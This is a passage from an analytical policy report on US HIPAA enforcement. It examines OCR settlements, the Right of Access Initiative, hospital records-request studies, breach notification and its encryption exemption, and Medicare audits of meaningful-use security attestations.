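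The published settlements and corrective action plans don't show the change yet. OCR did not list a risk management failure among the violations in any of the seven cases in the table. One reason is that it opened these investigations years before the video. Another is that the main charge was failure to do a proper risk analysis, and an organization without one has no list of risks that OCR could fault it for ignoring. When HHS summarized the Spencer Gifts plan two months after the video, it listed a risk analysis, a policy review and staff training, but no risk management plan. The test will be whether OCR starts to bring cases against organizations that did a good risk analysis but didn't act on it, and whether it asks them for logs.

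### Whether settlements changed behavior

OCR publishes the settlement agreements but not the reports that organizations file under them, so outsiders can't see whether a corrective action plan led to repairs. The best available evidence is the short list of organizations that have paid OCR more than once.

Oregon Health & Science University settled for $2.7 million in 2016 over widespread security weaknesses, and in 2025 OCR fined it $200,000 for failing to give a patient timely access to records. The two cases concern different controls, so the second is weak evidence of whether the first settlement improved security. The insurer WellPoint is a more troubling example. It paid $1.7 million in a 2013 security case, renamed itself Anthem, and in 2018 paid a record $16 million after what was then the largest health data breach.

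The closest repeat of an earlier failure came after technical assistance, a milder measure than a settlement. In 2010 OCR investigated the loss of an unencrypted flash drive at the University of Rochester Medical Center and gave the center this assistance. The center kept using unencrypted devices, lost another flash drive and a laptop, and paid $3 million in 2019.

The small number of repeats doesn't show that settlements usually work, because OCR collects money so rarely that a second payment is unlikely even if security stays bad. If 60 of the organizations that paid went on to have another large breach, about one would pay again at the 2024 rate of one payment for every 61 compliance reviews. OCR may well treat repeat offenders more harshly, which would raise the number, but we could see a handful of repeats whether corrective action plans changed a lot or almost nothing.

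In 2015, two Inspector General reviews of closed privacy and breach cases found gaps in OCR's follow-up. Most such cases end in informal corrective action without a settlement. In about a quarter of the cases where OCR had found a violation, its files did not fully document the organization's corrective action. Some staff rarely or never checked whether an organization had earlier compliance problems. The reviews are more than a decade old, and settlements get closer attention than these cases did, but OCR now has fewer investigators.

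Private lawsuits may push organizations harder than OCR settlements do. The February 2023 attack on Lehigh Valley began in the computer system of a physician group it had acquired, and the attackers posted clinical photographs of patients online when Lehigh Valley refused to pay. In *Ransomware Fallout*, a health lawyer's account of the case, Fisher (2026) notes that patients won a $65 million settlement fund in 2024, two years before OCR's $800,000 settlement, which he calls relatively light. If Lehigh Valley strengthened its security after the attack, the lawsuit is a more likely cause than a federal plan that arrived three and a half years later. But breach lawsuits mostly reward preventing visible harm and don't require anyone to check controls that haven't failed yet.

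OCR could better assess whether risk analyses improve under supervision by using documents it already collects. It reviews at least two risk analyses from OSF, about a year apart, and could score both on the 1-to-5 scale it used in the desk audits. It could do the same for every plan and publish the scores without naming the organizations. Because OCR approves the first analysis only after revisions, it would have to score the original draft. The scores would measure only the quality of the documents, so OCR would also need scan results or logs from the start and end of each plan to learn whether the systems had become safer.

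## The Right of Access Initiative

Unlike OSF's work on its risk management plan, which outsiders can't see, a provider's response to a records request is visible to the patient. The Privacy Rule normally requires providers to give patients the records they request within 30 days, for no more than a reasonable, cost-based fee. Since 2019, OCR has enforced this duty through a separate campaign, the Right of Access Initiative. Researchers have also tested compliance by telephoning hospitals and sending providers real requests.

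### What patients can ask for and check

A provider may take one 30-day extension if it tells the patient in writing why it is late and when the records will arrive. It must provide records in the format the patient asks for if it can readily do so. A parent, executor or other personal representative has the same right as the patient. G2 Intelligence's *Enforcement Trends* (2023), a guide for laboratories, explains that the fee may cover copying labor, supplies and postage, but not the cost of searching for records or maintaining the systems that hold them. For electronic copies, HHS guidance also lets a provider charge a flat fee of up to $6.50 instead of working out its costs.

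In August 2026 HHS still listed the limit as 30 days, although a cut to 15 had been reported. All the cases and studies below used the 30-day limit.

The duty to give patients access to their records is easy to verify because the patient has nearly all the evidence: the date of the request, the date the records arrived, the bill and the records themselves. To check laptop encryption, an investigator needs an inventory and system reports that only the hospital has. Patients also have a reason to complain when their records are late, whereas an unencrypted laptop doesn't affect them until it is stolen.

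Patients can't check everything, since they may not notice a missing page. Only a patient or a representative can make a valid request, so an outside tester needs patients willing to take part. But anyone can phone a records department and ask how it handles requests.

Providers often failed at this duty even though patients could see the failures. In 2016, trouble getting records became the most common complaint to OCR for the first time. Roger Severino, OCR's director when the initiative began, said publicly that he had given up trying to get his own records. OCR issued long guidance on access in 2016. Deven McGraw, who worked on it as an OCR deputy director, later joined a company that requested records for patients. She told For The Record (2020), a trade magazine, that she had expected the guidance to make getting records easy and "was so wrong".

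### Who has paid, and how much

OCR announced the initiative in April 2019 and settled its first case less than six months later. The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Violation Fines* lists the payments, and the August 2026 settlement with Azul Vision brings their number to 55.

| Year | Access cases with a payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | $170,000 |
| 2020 | 11 | $537,500 |
| 2021 | 12 | $857,150 |
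| 2022 | 17 | $859,000 |
| 2023 | 4 | $271,500 |
| 2024 | 6 | $480,200 |
| 2025 | 2 | $312,500 |
| 2026, to August | 1 | $50,000 |

Payments range from $3,500 to $240,000, with a median of $55,000. The 55 payments total about $3.5 million, less than a quarter of what Anthem paid in 2018 for a single breach. Seven were civil money penalties and the rest were settlements.

Many of the providers that paid were small, including a solo dentist in Pennsylvania ($30,000), a psychotherapist in Pittsburgh ($15,000) and a psychiatric practice in Virginia ($3,500). A psychiatric practice in California paid $28,000 after ignoring one patient's yearly records requests for five years. A Georgia dental practice paid OCR $80,000 after refusing to release a patient's records until she paid a $170 copying fee.

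Large organizations have also paid under the initiative. Memorial Hermann, a Texas health system, made the largest payment after a patient asked five times for complete records. Concentra, the company with the unencrypted laptops, paid $112,500 in December 2025 in a case where, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Health Company Pays $112,500 to Settle HIPAA Right to Access Enforcement Action*, the patient had made six requests. An access case is much simpler to prove than a security case, so OCR can pursue even a one-dentist office. The initiative is therefore one of the few parts of HIPAA enforcement that a small practice has much reason to notice.

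G2 Intelligence found the same sequence in almost every case. A patient complains, OCR gives the provider technical assistance, the provider ignores some or all of it, and the patient complains again. OCR seeks a payment only after the second complaint. This pattern shows that a provider could usually avoid paying by complying after the first complaint, which leaves little reason to comply before one. It doesn't show that technical assistance is useless, because the cases exclude providers that took the advice and sent the records.

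OCR has since shifted its attention to risk analysis. The HIPAA Journal's *Azul Vision Settles HIPAA Right of Access Case for $50,000* counted Azul's payment as the ninth of 2026, and it was the first that year over the right of access.

### Azul Vision

Azul Vision provides eye care at 31 clinics in California. A patient asked for her records on January 9, 2023, and complained to OCR on April 27. Azul gave her access on January 6, 2025, 728 days after her request. The limit was 60 days even with an extension. In August 2026, both sides signed a settlement that required Azul to pay $50,000 and undergo two years of monitoring. Azul did not admit liability.

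Fisher (2026), in *Record Access Remains an Issue*, complained that OCR had disclosed too little for other providers to learn from. OCR did not explain whether Azul had ignored the request, tried to answer it, or received technical assistance first.

The corrective action plan is more informative. Every 90 days, HHS will receive a list of the requests for records that Azul has received, with:

- the dates Azul received and completed each request;
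- the format the patient asked for and the format Azul provided;
- the number of pages, if on paper, and the cost.

Azul must also send its documentation for any request it denied. Over two years it must submit about eight lists, from which an investigator could calculate the share of requests Azul met on time and the longest wait. OSF's plan required almost nothing like this, and the desk auditors saw records of at most a handful of requests.

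The lists are good evidence of operating effectiveness because they cover every request over a stated period. But Azul compiles them, so a request that its staff lost or ignored might not appear. OCR could check for such omissions by asking some patients when they made requests, but the plan doesn't provide for this. The rest of Azul's reporting is mostly attestations that staff have received the new policies and completed training.

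Erie County Medical Center in Buffalo accepted this term before Azul did. It agreed to send the same kind of list every 90 days when it paid $50,000 in 2022, HealthITSecurity reported.

### Phoning the hospitals

*Assessment of US Hospital Compliance With Regulations for Patients’ Requests for Medical Records* (Lye, Forman and colleagues, 2018) compared the answers that hospital records departments gave by phone with each hospital's own request form. The sample was the top 20 US hospitals in each of 16 specialties from a national ranking, or 86 hospitals after removing duplicates. Between August and December 2017, a caller posing as a patient phoned the departments with a script and reached 83 of the 86.

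Hospitals' forms often differed from what their staff said by phone. All 83 hospitals told the caller that they could release an entire medical record, but only 44 (53 percent) offered that choice on the form. Thirty-nine said by phone that they could email records, while 27 listed email on the form. Twenty-nine hospitals gave exact fees on their forms or websites, and only nine of them quoted the same fees by phone.

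Of the 82 hospitals that quoted a price for a 200-page record, 48 quoted more than $6.50, and one quoted $541.50. The $6.50 is an optional flat fee for electronic records, and the caller asked for mailed copies, so a higher price doesn't prove a violation. But it is hard to see how copying 200 pages could cost $541.50. Three hospitals reported average waits of more than 30 days, and six of 81 gave wait times that could exceed their state's limit.

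One of those six, the researchers' own hospital in New Haven, gave an answer that did not match its official policy. Managers at three of the others later told the researchers that their hospitals' answers had not matched policy either. Staff could have been breaking the policy or describing it badly to a caller. *Secret shopper studies*, a methods paper, recommends that callers act out a real case to learn what staff do rather than what they say they do. Lye and colleagues never submitted a request, so they measured only what hospitals said they would do. They thought these answers probably described the best case, since hospitals had little reason to promise more than they would deliver.

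### Sending real requests

Between February and September 2019, Ciitizen, a company that collected medical records for patients, mainly people with cancer, sent signed requests from its users to 210 providers. McGraw, Fitter and Taylor, in *Health Care Provider Compliance with the HIPAA Right of Individual Access*, scored each response from one star to five. One star meant the provider had broken the rule, and two meant it had complied only after two or more calls to supervisors or privacy officials.

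Ciitizen gave 95 providers (45 percent) one star and 13 more two stars. Together they make up the 51 percent it reported as failing or needing heavy prompting. Of the 95, 82 failed on format, usually by refusing to send records through ordinary email or to Ciitizen's portal. Only 17 missed the deadline, and two charged too much. If Ciitizen had accepted any format except paper, 71 of the 95 would have passed. A patient who receives records by encrypted email or on a CD may be inconvenienced, but is much better off than Azul's patient.

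Ciitizen also phoned almost 3,000 institutions, and 56 percent gave answers that indicated a violation. About 24 percent described fees that broke the rules, yet only two of the 210 providers charged such fees when they received a real request. The comparison is rough because the samples differed and Ciitizen's staff had argued with providers over fees, but it is still a reason to trust phone surveys less than real requests.

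A single request is also weak evidence of how a provider usually performs. Of 16 providers that received more than one request, only four improved, while the other 12 got worse, varied between good and bad responses, or kept responding poorly. A provider that mishandles one request in five will pass a single test 80 percent of the time, but ten in a row only about 11 percent of the time.

Ciitizen's third scorecard, in 2020, covered 820 providers, and the share failing or needing heavy prompting fell to 27 percent. HealthITSecurity's *Ciitizen* reported a "significant improvement", but missed deadlines contributed to 46 percent of the failures, up from 20 percent. Format problems contributed to 65 percent, down from about 85. Because the 27 percent includes some providers that eventually complied, the share that failed outright was probably between 18 and 27 percent, which gives the ranges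 below.

| Share of all providers scored | November 2019 (210) | 2020 (820) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, or needed repeated escalation | 51% | 27% |
| Failed on format | 39% | about 12–18% |
| Missed the deadline | 8% | about 8–12% |
| Earned five stars | 20% | 28% |

Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from providers becoming more willing to send records in the format Ciitizen requested. There is no sign that they became more punctual.

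No published test since 2020 appears to have repeated the exercise. Newer research mostly measures other things, such as patients' access to radiology results, which hospitals now release without a request (Pollock, Tariq and colleagues, 2025, *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act*).

### How much credit enforcement deserves

Enforcement probably accounts for a small part of the measured gain. OCR had collected only two payments under the initiative when the third scorecard came out, each of $85,000. One was from Korunda Medical, a Florida pain clinic, in a case that involved records in the wrong format, and the publicity may have made some providers more careful about format. But two payments are a weak threat to the health care industry, and most of the initiative's cases have concerned delay or refusal, where the scorecards show no progress.

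Familiarity with Ciitizen is a more plausible explanation. Its staff had spent 2019 phoning supervisors to explain the rules, and the company had published each provider's score by name. Seema Verma, who ran Medicare, praised the scorecard in a speech, according to KFF Health News' *Startup Seeks To Hold Doctors, Hospitals Accountable On Patient Record Requests*. By 2020, a records clerk might well have recognized a Ciitizen request and known that the company would argue. Ciitizen worried that its users were getting better treatment than other patients.

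The company also credited the vendors that process record requests for many providers. If a few of them began accepting email delivery, hundreds of providers' scores could rise together, which would fit a gain concentrated in format.

The trend is harder to interpret because the sample changed. Ciitizen scored 51 providers, then 210, then 820, choosing them by where its users had been treated. The HIPAA Journal's *Ciitizen HIPAA Right of Access Study Shows Significant Improvement in Compliance* reports the company's response that the earlier results had matched its phone survey of 3,000 institutions. That supports the 2019 figure, but it doesn't show that the 820 providers scored in 2020 were comparable to the earlier ones.

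Online access was spreading at the same time. In a hospital survey by ONC (2022), the federal health technology office, the share of hospitals whose patients could see their information through an app rose from 38 percent in 2017 to 70 percent in 2019 and was still 70 percent in 2021. Most of that rise probably came too early for the initiative to have caused it. Ciitizen did not score portals or apps, because they held only part of the record, so online access can't have raised Ciitizen's scores directly, though it may have left records departments with fewer requests to handle.

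The federal information-blocking rule, which requires providers to give patients electronic access without delay, began to apply in April 2021 and extended to all electronic health information in October 2022. It took effect too late to explain the 2020 scorecard, though Ciitizen thought the attention around the rule's publication had helped. The rule later had a large effect on patients in at least one place, Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which used to hold radiology reports for three business days and pathology reports for 14 days, and never released clinical notes electronically. Vanderbilt switched to immediate release through its portal in January 2021, ahead of the deadline, according to *Unsolicited Patient Complaints Following the 21st Century Cures Act Information-Blocking Rule*.

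Vanderbilt could make that change once, in its software, while answering requests on time takes staff time every month. Its portal reached only the 59 percent of its patients who had enrolled. Patients who want their complete records may still have to ask for them.

Nobody has measured how the 53 later access cases affected patients in general, but they helped some of the people who complained. A New York retina practice that had kept a patient waiting almost five months sent her records three days after OCR opened its investigation. But Azul's patient waited another 20 months after she complained.

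## Breach notification and the public list of breaches

Azul's patient knew that her records were late, but patients whose records have been stolen usually can't find out on their own. The Breach Notification Rule therefore requires the organization that lost the records to tell them. Two side effects of the rule matter for verification. It has produced a public list of breaches going back to 2009, and its exemption for encrypted data applies only if the encryption was working on the device that went missing.

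### Who has to be told

An organization must write to every affected patient without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach, according to the *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* that the HHS Office for Civil Rights wrote for 2024. The letter must explain what happened, what kinds of data were involved, and how patients can protect themselves. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the organization must also alert prominent news outlets there. A business associate has the same 60 days to tell its client, which remains responsible for making sure patients are notified.

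The organization must also notify HHS. If a breach affects 500 or more people, it notifies HHS at the same time as the patients, and OCR posts the case on a public website with the organization's name, the number of people affected, the type of breach and where the data was kept. The organization reports smaller breaches to HHS in a yearly batch, and OCR doesn't list them.

The rule favors notification when the facts are unclear. An improper use or disclosure of patient data counts as a breach unless the organization can show a low probability that the data was compromised, based on factors such as who received it and whether they looked at it.

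OCR opened an investigation into all 663 breaches from 2024 that affected 500 or more people, and into two of the 74,299 smaller ones. Investigating every small breach would make little sense, since most are incidents like test results mailed to the wrong patient, and they affected fewer than five people on average. But each organization counts its own affected people, and counting 500 instead of 499 changes an investigation from very unlikely to certain.

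### The encryption exemption

The duty to notify covers only "unsecured" data. An organization does not have to notify anyone if it encrypted the data by a method that meets HHS's guidance, which relies on processes tested by NIST. The guidance also requires that the key still be safe, so a stolen laptop doesn't qualify if its password was taped to it.

The duty to notify depends on whether the lost device was encrypted when it was lost. A policy of encrypting laptops doesn't remove that duty, and neither does encryption on other laptops. Concentra had encrypted 73 percent of its laptops in October 2008, so under today's rule, the theft of a random laptop would have had a 73 percent chance of requiring no notice. Each further laptop the company encrypted would have raised that chance. Even under the Fifth Circuit's lenient reading of the Security Rule, a hospital must notify patients when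 an unencrypted drive disappears.

The exemption also takes little effort to administer. No auditor has to visit, and the organization has its own reason to keep an inventory, because it needs to know whether a missing machine was encrypted. But the organization makes this judgment itself. If it wrongly concludes that a laptop was encrypted, it sends no letters and OCR receives no report, so probably nobody will notice the mistake.

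The best evidence that exempting encrypted data from breach notification changes behavior comes from state laws that preceded the federal rule. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Some states had passed notification laws that exempted all encrypted data, and others had passed laws without this blanket exemption. After the law, the share of hospitals using encryption software rose from 38 to 52 percent in states with the exemption and from 50 to 54 percent in the others. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, Miller and Tucker found that the exemption raised adoption by about 11 percentage points. There was no such extra rise in states that had the exemption but excused hospitals from the notification law altogether, which makes it more likely that the exemption was the cause.

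However, the hospitals that adopted encryption didn't have fewer publicized breaches. Miller and Tucker estimated that adoption raised a hospital's chance of a publicized breach by 1.5 percentage points a year, against an average of 1.9 percent. An effect that large is hard to believe. Volunteers collected the breach data from news stories and public records, and the number of breaches was small. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff may grow careless with equipment they believe is encrypted, but say this is speculation.

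The survey's definition of "adoption" may better explain the lack of improvement. It asked whether a hospital used encryption, not how many of its machines had it, so a hospital in Concentra's position would have answered yes. Many state exemptions also applied even if the thief had the key. In 2006, a thief took a laptop with encrypted data on 28,400 patients of Troy Beaumont Hospital in Michigan from a nurse's vehicle. The nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. The federal exemption is better designed because it does not apply when the thief also has the key.

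### From stolen laptops to hacked servers

The public list shows a large change in how organizations lose data. *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) analyzed 6,612 breaches reported between October 2009 and December 2025. Theft accounted for 135 of the 199 breaches reported in 2010, but 10 of 535 in 2024. Hacking increased, as the table shows.

| Year of report | Large breaches | Hacking | All other causes | Involving a business associate |
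|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 199 | 8 | 191 | 46 |
| 2013 | 276 | 27 | 249 | 67 |
| 2016 | 328 | 114 | 214 | 68 |
| 2019 | 511 | 314 | 197 | 119 |
| 2020 | 663 | 457 | 206 | 264 |
| 2022 | 719 | 569 | 150 | 254 |
| 2023 | 741 | 603 | 138 | 278 |

The table stops at 2023 because the study's count for 2024 is well short of the 742 reports that OCR received that year. OCR's figures for breaches that occurred in 2024 show the same pattern, with 534 hacking cases, 16 thefts and 2 losses.

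The absolute number of thefts on the list fell, so the growth of hacking can't explain the decline. The exemption is probably part of the reason, because thefts of encrypted laptops don't appear on the list. But the exemption applied to every organization in the country from the same date, so there is no comparison group, and other things changed over the same years. Manufacturers built encryption into ordinary laptops and phones. Hospitals moved records from individual machines to central servers. OCR also fined and settled with organizations over lost devices.

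Outsiders also can't calculate how often encryption works when a laptop goes missing, because the exemption means that nobody has to report lost devices that were encrypted. Sixteen reported thefts in a year could mean that thieves took 20 laptops and four were encrypted, or that they took 2,000 and nearly all were. A yearly count of missing devices, with the number encrypted, would provide the rate with little effort. It would be better evidence of operating effectiveness than anything in OSF's corrective action plan.

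The exemption now matters much less than it did. It works for a stolen laptop because the thief doesn't have the encryption key. But an attacker who logs in with an employee's stolen password can read whatever records the employee can, even if the disk is encrypted. In 2024, 582 of the 663 large breaches involved network servers or email, and only 16 involved laptops or other portable devices. Other controls have no equivalent incentive. Organizations often told OCR that they had added multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password to log in, after a breach. OCR's investigators found that many had waited until then to add it.

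### Why more reports don't prove worse security

In its 2024 review of OCR's audits, the HHS Office of Inspector General cited an 87 percent rise in large breaches between 2016 and 2022. Small breaches rose 10 percent. Because successful attacks had increased, the office asked whether OCR's enforcement was working. OCR's newer reports to Congress have more recent breach figures.

| Year of breach | Affecting 500 or more people | Affecting fewer than 500 |
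|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 656 | 66,509 |
| 2021 | 609 | 63,571 |
| 2022 | 626 | 63,966 |
| 2023 | 732 | 68,315 |
| 2024 | 663 | 74,299 |

An 87 percent rise to 626 implies about 335 large breaches in 2016, so the 2024 figure is almost double that. Nearly all of the growth had happened by 2020, and the number has fluctuated since.

The number of breaches on the list is a poor measure of how well hospitals protect data, partly because attackers changed. Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025), in *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*, found 30 ransomware cases on the list in 2016 and 222 in 2021. A hospital could have improved its defenses every year and still suffered more breaches if the number and skill of attackers grew faster. Between 2016 and 2022, reports of hacking rose by 455 while reports of all other causes fell by 64. Hospitals may have become better at what they control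 most directly, such as keeping track of laptops, while their networks became harder to protect.

The number of reported breaches also depends on how many are detected. A hospital that starts reviewing its access logs will find employees who looked up their neighbors' records, and will have to report those breaches. Ransomware attackers reveal the attack to demand payment, but someone who quietly copies a database may never be caught. Some of the growth in reports may therefore reflect a shift to attacks that are easier to notice.

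Vendors also complicate the count, because one break-in at a vendor can expose the patients of many hospitals and lead to many reports. In Ignatovski's figures, 2020 had 152 more large breaches than 2019, and 145 more that involved a business associate. A few vendor break-ins could account for much of that increase, even if security at the hospitals did not change.

Counting people instead of breaches doesn't help much. Large breaches in 2024 affected about 243 million people, but the attack on Change Healthcare accounted for 192 million of them. The Maryland Health Care Commission's *Health Care Data Breaches* (2025) attributes more than half of the records breached nationwide to the attack on Anthem in 2015, a group of vendor breaches in 2023, and Change Healthcare. A total that depends on so few events can rise or fall tenfold even if ordinary practice doesn't change.

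Breach counts can measure security only if we also know how many attacks the organizations faced and how many they stopped. The Breach Notification Rule doesn't require them to report either number.

### Whether disclosure makes organizations more careful

In theory, disclosure makes companies spend more on security because they fear losing customers. Most of the research concerns state notification laws, which cover many kinds of company. California's took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. Because the laws took effect at different times, researchers can compare the change in breaches at companies newly subject to a law with the change at other companies, a method called difference-in-differences.

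Two studies that used this method reached conflicting conclusions. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant reduction, which was larger at companies that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. It also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

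Both studies face the problem that notification laws reveal breaches that would otherwise have stayed secret. This raises the count, so a real decrease could go undetected, and a finding of a decrease is harder to dismiss. However, difference-in-differences estimates can be biased when states adopt their laws in different years, as they did here. The evidence leans slightly toward a real effect at companies that, like hospitals, hold sensitive data, but I would not put much weight on it.

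*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that companies were more likely to increase their cybersecurity investment after their states passed breach notification laws. Investors also demanded a lower return on these companies' shares, which suggests they saw the companies as less risky. But a company can spend more on security without having controls that work, as Concentra did when it bought encryption software.

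*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used Federal Trade Commission data to estimate that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent. Kesari (2024) compared the laws' provisions and found that requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 percent, while requiring notice to consumers, or letting them sue, had small effects. Laws that did not exclude low-risk breaches increased reports by 4 percent, perhaps because people who receive too many letters stop reading them. The federal health rule has both of the better features, since organizations must notify HHS and can skip notice if they show that the risk is low.

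Regulators seem to matter more than consumers, which fits what happened after thieves stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot in 2014. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. If customers were angry, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business, but the study found no sign that they did in the ten or so weeks after the disclosure. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 10 percent loss, but the study measured the number of visits more precisely, and it barely changed.

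Patients are even less free to leave than shoppers, because their insurance, their doctors and the distance to the next hospital limit their choices. If notification makes hospitals more careful, the more likely reasons are the investigation that follows every large breach and lawsuits like the one that cost Lehigh Valley $65 million.

### Breaches that nobody reports, or reports late

Some breaches never reach OCR's public list. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) documents 374 ransomware attacks on health care providers from 2016 to 2021, using news reports, company statements and the forums where criminals advertise stolen data. Of these, 84 (22 percent) did not appear on OCR's list. Some probably affected fewer than 500 people, and in others the provider may have concluded that the attackers had locked the data without taking it. The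 share of known attacks that providers improperly failed to report is therefore lower than 22 percent, but attacks that left no public trace are missing from both the paper's data and OCR's list.

Late reports were more common than missing ones. Of the 290 attacks on OCR's list, victims reported 203 more than 60 days after the attack, and the share of all attacks reported late grew from 40 percent in 2016 to 58 percent in 2021. The legal deadline runs from discovery, but victims usually discover ransomware quickly, so counting from the attack should make little difference. Working out whose data the attackers took is slower, and OSF reported its breach about six months after finding the ransomware.

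OCR included late notice in its case against OSF, so Neprash and colleagues aren't quite right to attribute the delays partly to the lack of any penalty for lateness. But OCR collects money from so few organizations that the risk of a penalty for lateness alone is tiny.

OCR's desk audits had suggested that notifications were more timely, but they covered only small breaches, and working out who was affected takes much less time for a misdirected letter than for an attack on a hospital's servers.

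The audits also suggest that many vendors don't recognize breaches, since 32 of the 41 audited reported none. The HHS Office for Civil Rights says in one place that these vendors reported never having had a breach, and in another that they reported none during the period audited, which is easier to believe. Even so, only five of the 103 covered entities audited on breach notices reported no breach. Part of the gap is real, because a clinic that mails thousands of letters will misdirect some, while an accounting firm may handle patient data only occasionally. But many of the vendors hadn't known about the duty to report, so they probably weren't looking for breaches.

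The main limit of a self-reporting duty is that it depends on the organization's ability to detect its own failures, which is itself a control, and often a weak one. In its 2024 investigations, OCR found organizations that never reviewed their records of system activity, or did so only after an incident. Such an organization can truthfully report no breaches for years and so appear safer than a hospital that checks its logs every week.

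Breach reports also don't reveal a failed control until it leads to a breach. M.D. Anderson left thousands of computers unencrypted for years but reported only the three devices that went missing. Still, most of what OCR knows about real failures comes from notification, because it brings in hundreds of cases a year that no audit would have found. The work of Neprash and colleagues suggests an inexpensive way to make notification more reliable. OCR could routinely compare its list with news reports and criminals' own announcements, and ask the organizations missing from the list why they didn't report.

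## Attestation and certification under the health records incentive program

Under the HITECH Act, the federal government began paying doctors and hospitals in 2011 for making "meaningful use" of electronic health records. Like breach notification, the program relied on self-reporting. To collect the payments, a provider had to attest that it met a list of requirements, including a security risk analysis. It also had to use software that had passed a certification test.

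### What providers attested to

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs Medicare, administered the program. Doctors entered figures in an online system and declared that they had met the program's measures. In the first stage, Medicare required 15 core measures and five more from a menu of ten. Ten of the core measures set percentage thresholds, such as sending more than 40 percent of prescriptions electronically.

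Providers had to answer only yes or no for the security measure. It required them to "conduct or review a security risk analysis", install updates as necessary and correct the deficiencies they found, so one "yes" covered both finding risks and fixing them. The IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals, noted that this was the only privacy and security measure for 2011. The Security Rule had required the same work since 2005, so in this respect the government was paying providers to do what the law already required.

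A doctor who joined the program in 2011 could collect up to $43,720 in incentive payments over five years, and from 2015 Medicare cut its fees to doctors who had not qualified. CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Active Registrations* (2018) gives the payment totals up to September 2018.

| Recipients | Number paid | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 5,007 | $21.8 billion |
| Doctors and other professionals, through Medicare | 311,991 | $9.6 billion |
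| Doctors and other professionals, through Medicaid | 213,520 | $6.5 billion |
| Professionals in private Medicare plans | 16,049 | $0.5 billion |
| Total | 546,567 | $38.4 billion |

This is about 265 times what OCR collected in HIPAA settlements and penalties between 2003 and October 2024. The average hospital received more than $4 million. Some payments did not depend on a risk analysis, because Medicaid also paid providers in their first year for adopting or upgrading certified software. But about 314,000 Medicare providers completed the first stage, which included a risk analysis.

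The incentive payments sped up the purchase of electronic records software. According to *Health Affairs*, a Healthcare Innovation news report on a study in the journal of the same name, researchers compared eligible and ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015 and credited the program with raising yearly growth in adoption by 7.9 percentage points. It is much easier to falsely claim to have done a risk analysis than to fake an electronic records system for long, since staff either use the system or don't.

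### What Medicare's auditors found

CMS hired a contractor, Figliozzi and Company, to check the attestations. National Law Review (2013) reported that most of the checks would be desk audits. At first the contractor audited providers only after CMS had paid them, but in January 2013 CMS added audits before payment.

Steve Spearman, who runs a security consulting firm, obtained the audit results through a freedom-of-information request. *Meaningful Use Audit Outcomes* (Spearman, 2014) reports them as of September 2014.

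| Audits | Completed | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, before payment | 3,820 | 821 | 21.5% |
| Professionals, after payment | 4,601 | 1,106 | 24.0% |
| Hospitals, after payment | 613 | 29 | 4.7% |

In *EPs and EHs Audited for Meaningful Use*, Tate suggests that professionals failed audits far more often than hospitals did because hospitals, unlike small practices, have staff who specialize in the rules. That seems likely, especially since an audit mostly tests whether someone kept the paperwork.

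A provider that failed an audit had to return its entire incentive payment for that year unless it won an appeal. The average amount was $16,863 for a professional and about $1.13 million for a hospital. HIT Consultant's *Meaningful Use Audits Could Return $33M in Incentive Payments* (2014) gave a total that matches the amount for the 29 failing hospitals alone. At the average amount, the professionals who failed audits after payment would add nearly $19 million, bringing the total to about $52 million. CMS requested these sums before appeals, so it probably recovered less.

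The share of failures caused by a missing risk analysis is less clear. CMS sorted the professionals' failures into only two categories, use of uncertified software and unmet "objectives and associated measures". Nearly all fell into the second, which covers everything other than uncertified software. According to National Law Review, CMS named the missing security risk assessment as one of the most frequent problems. MedCity News (2014) reported that most failures came from missing documentation, either of the program's measures or of the risk analysis.

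HIT Consultant went further, citing "strong anecdotal evidence" that an inadequate risk analysis was the most common reason for failing. But it was reporting on an infographic from Spearman's firm, which sells risk analyses, so the claim deserves some caution.

### The Inspector General's random sample

A better estimate comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017). The office drew 100 professionals at random from 250,470 whom Medicare had paid between May 2011 and June 2014, leaving out those the contractor had already audited. It asked each for the documents behind the attestation. Fourteen had received money they weren't entitled to:

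- six could not provide a security risk assessment;
- four could not show that they had produced a required list of patients;
- three lacked the patient data behind the figures they had reported;
- one had reported on 90 days instead of a full year;
- one saw fewer than 20 percent of patients at a site with certified software, when the rule required at least 50 percent.

One professional had two of these problems. From its sample of 100 professionals, the office estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid $729 million, or 12 percent of the $6.1 billion that the pool had received. The estimate is rough because the sample was small, and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from $402 million to $1.06 billion. The contractor's audits of professionals after payment had sought less than $19 million.

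The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS review a random sample of attestations and try to recover the rest of the money. CMS agreed only in part and pointed to its audits of the providers it considered riskiest. The office replied that those audits were missing the errors it had found.

CMS's targeting seems to have worked, because 24 percent of the professionals in its post-payment audits failed, compared with 14 percent of the random sample. But the contractor had completed only about 8,400 audits of professionals in more than three years, so most who attested wrongly faced little risk of being caught. CMS needed some targeted audits, which are better for recovering money, and some random ones, because only random audits show how far to trust the attestations nobody has checked.

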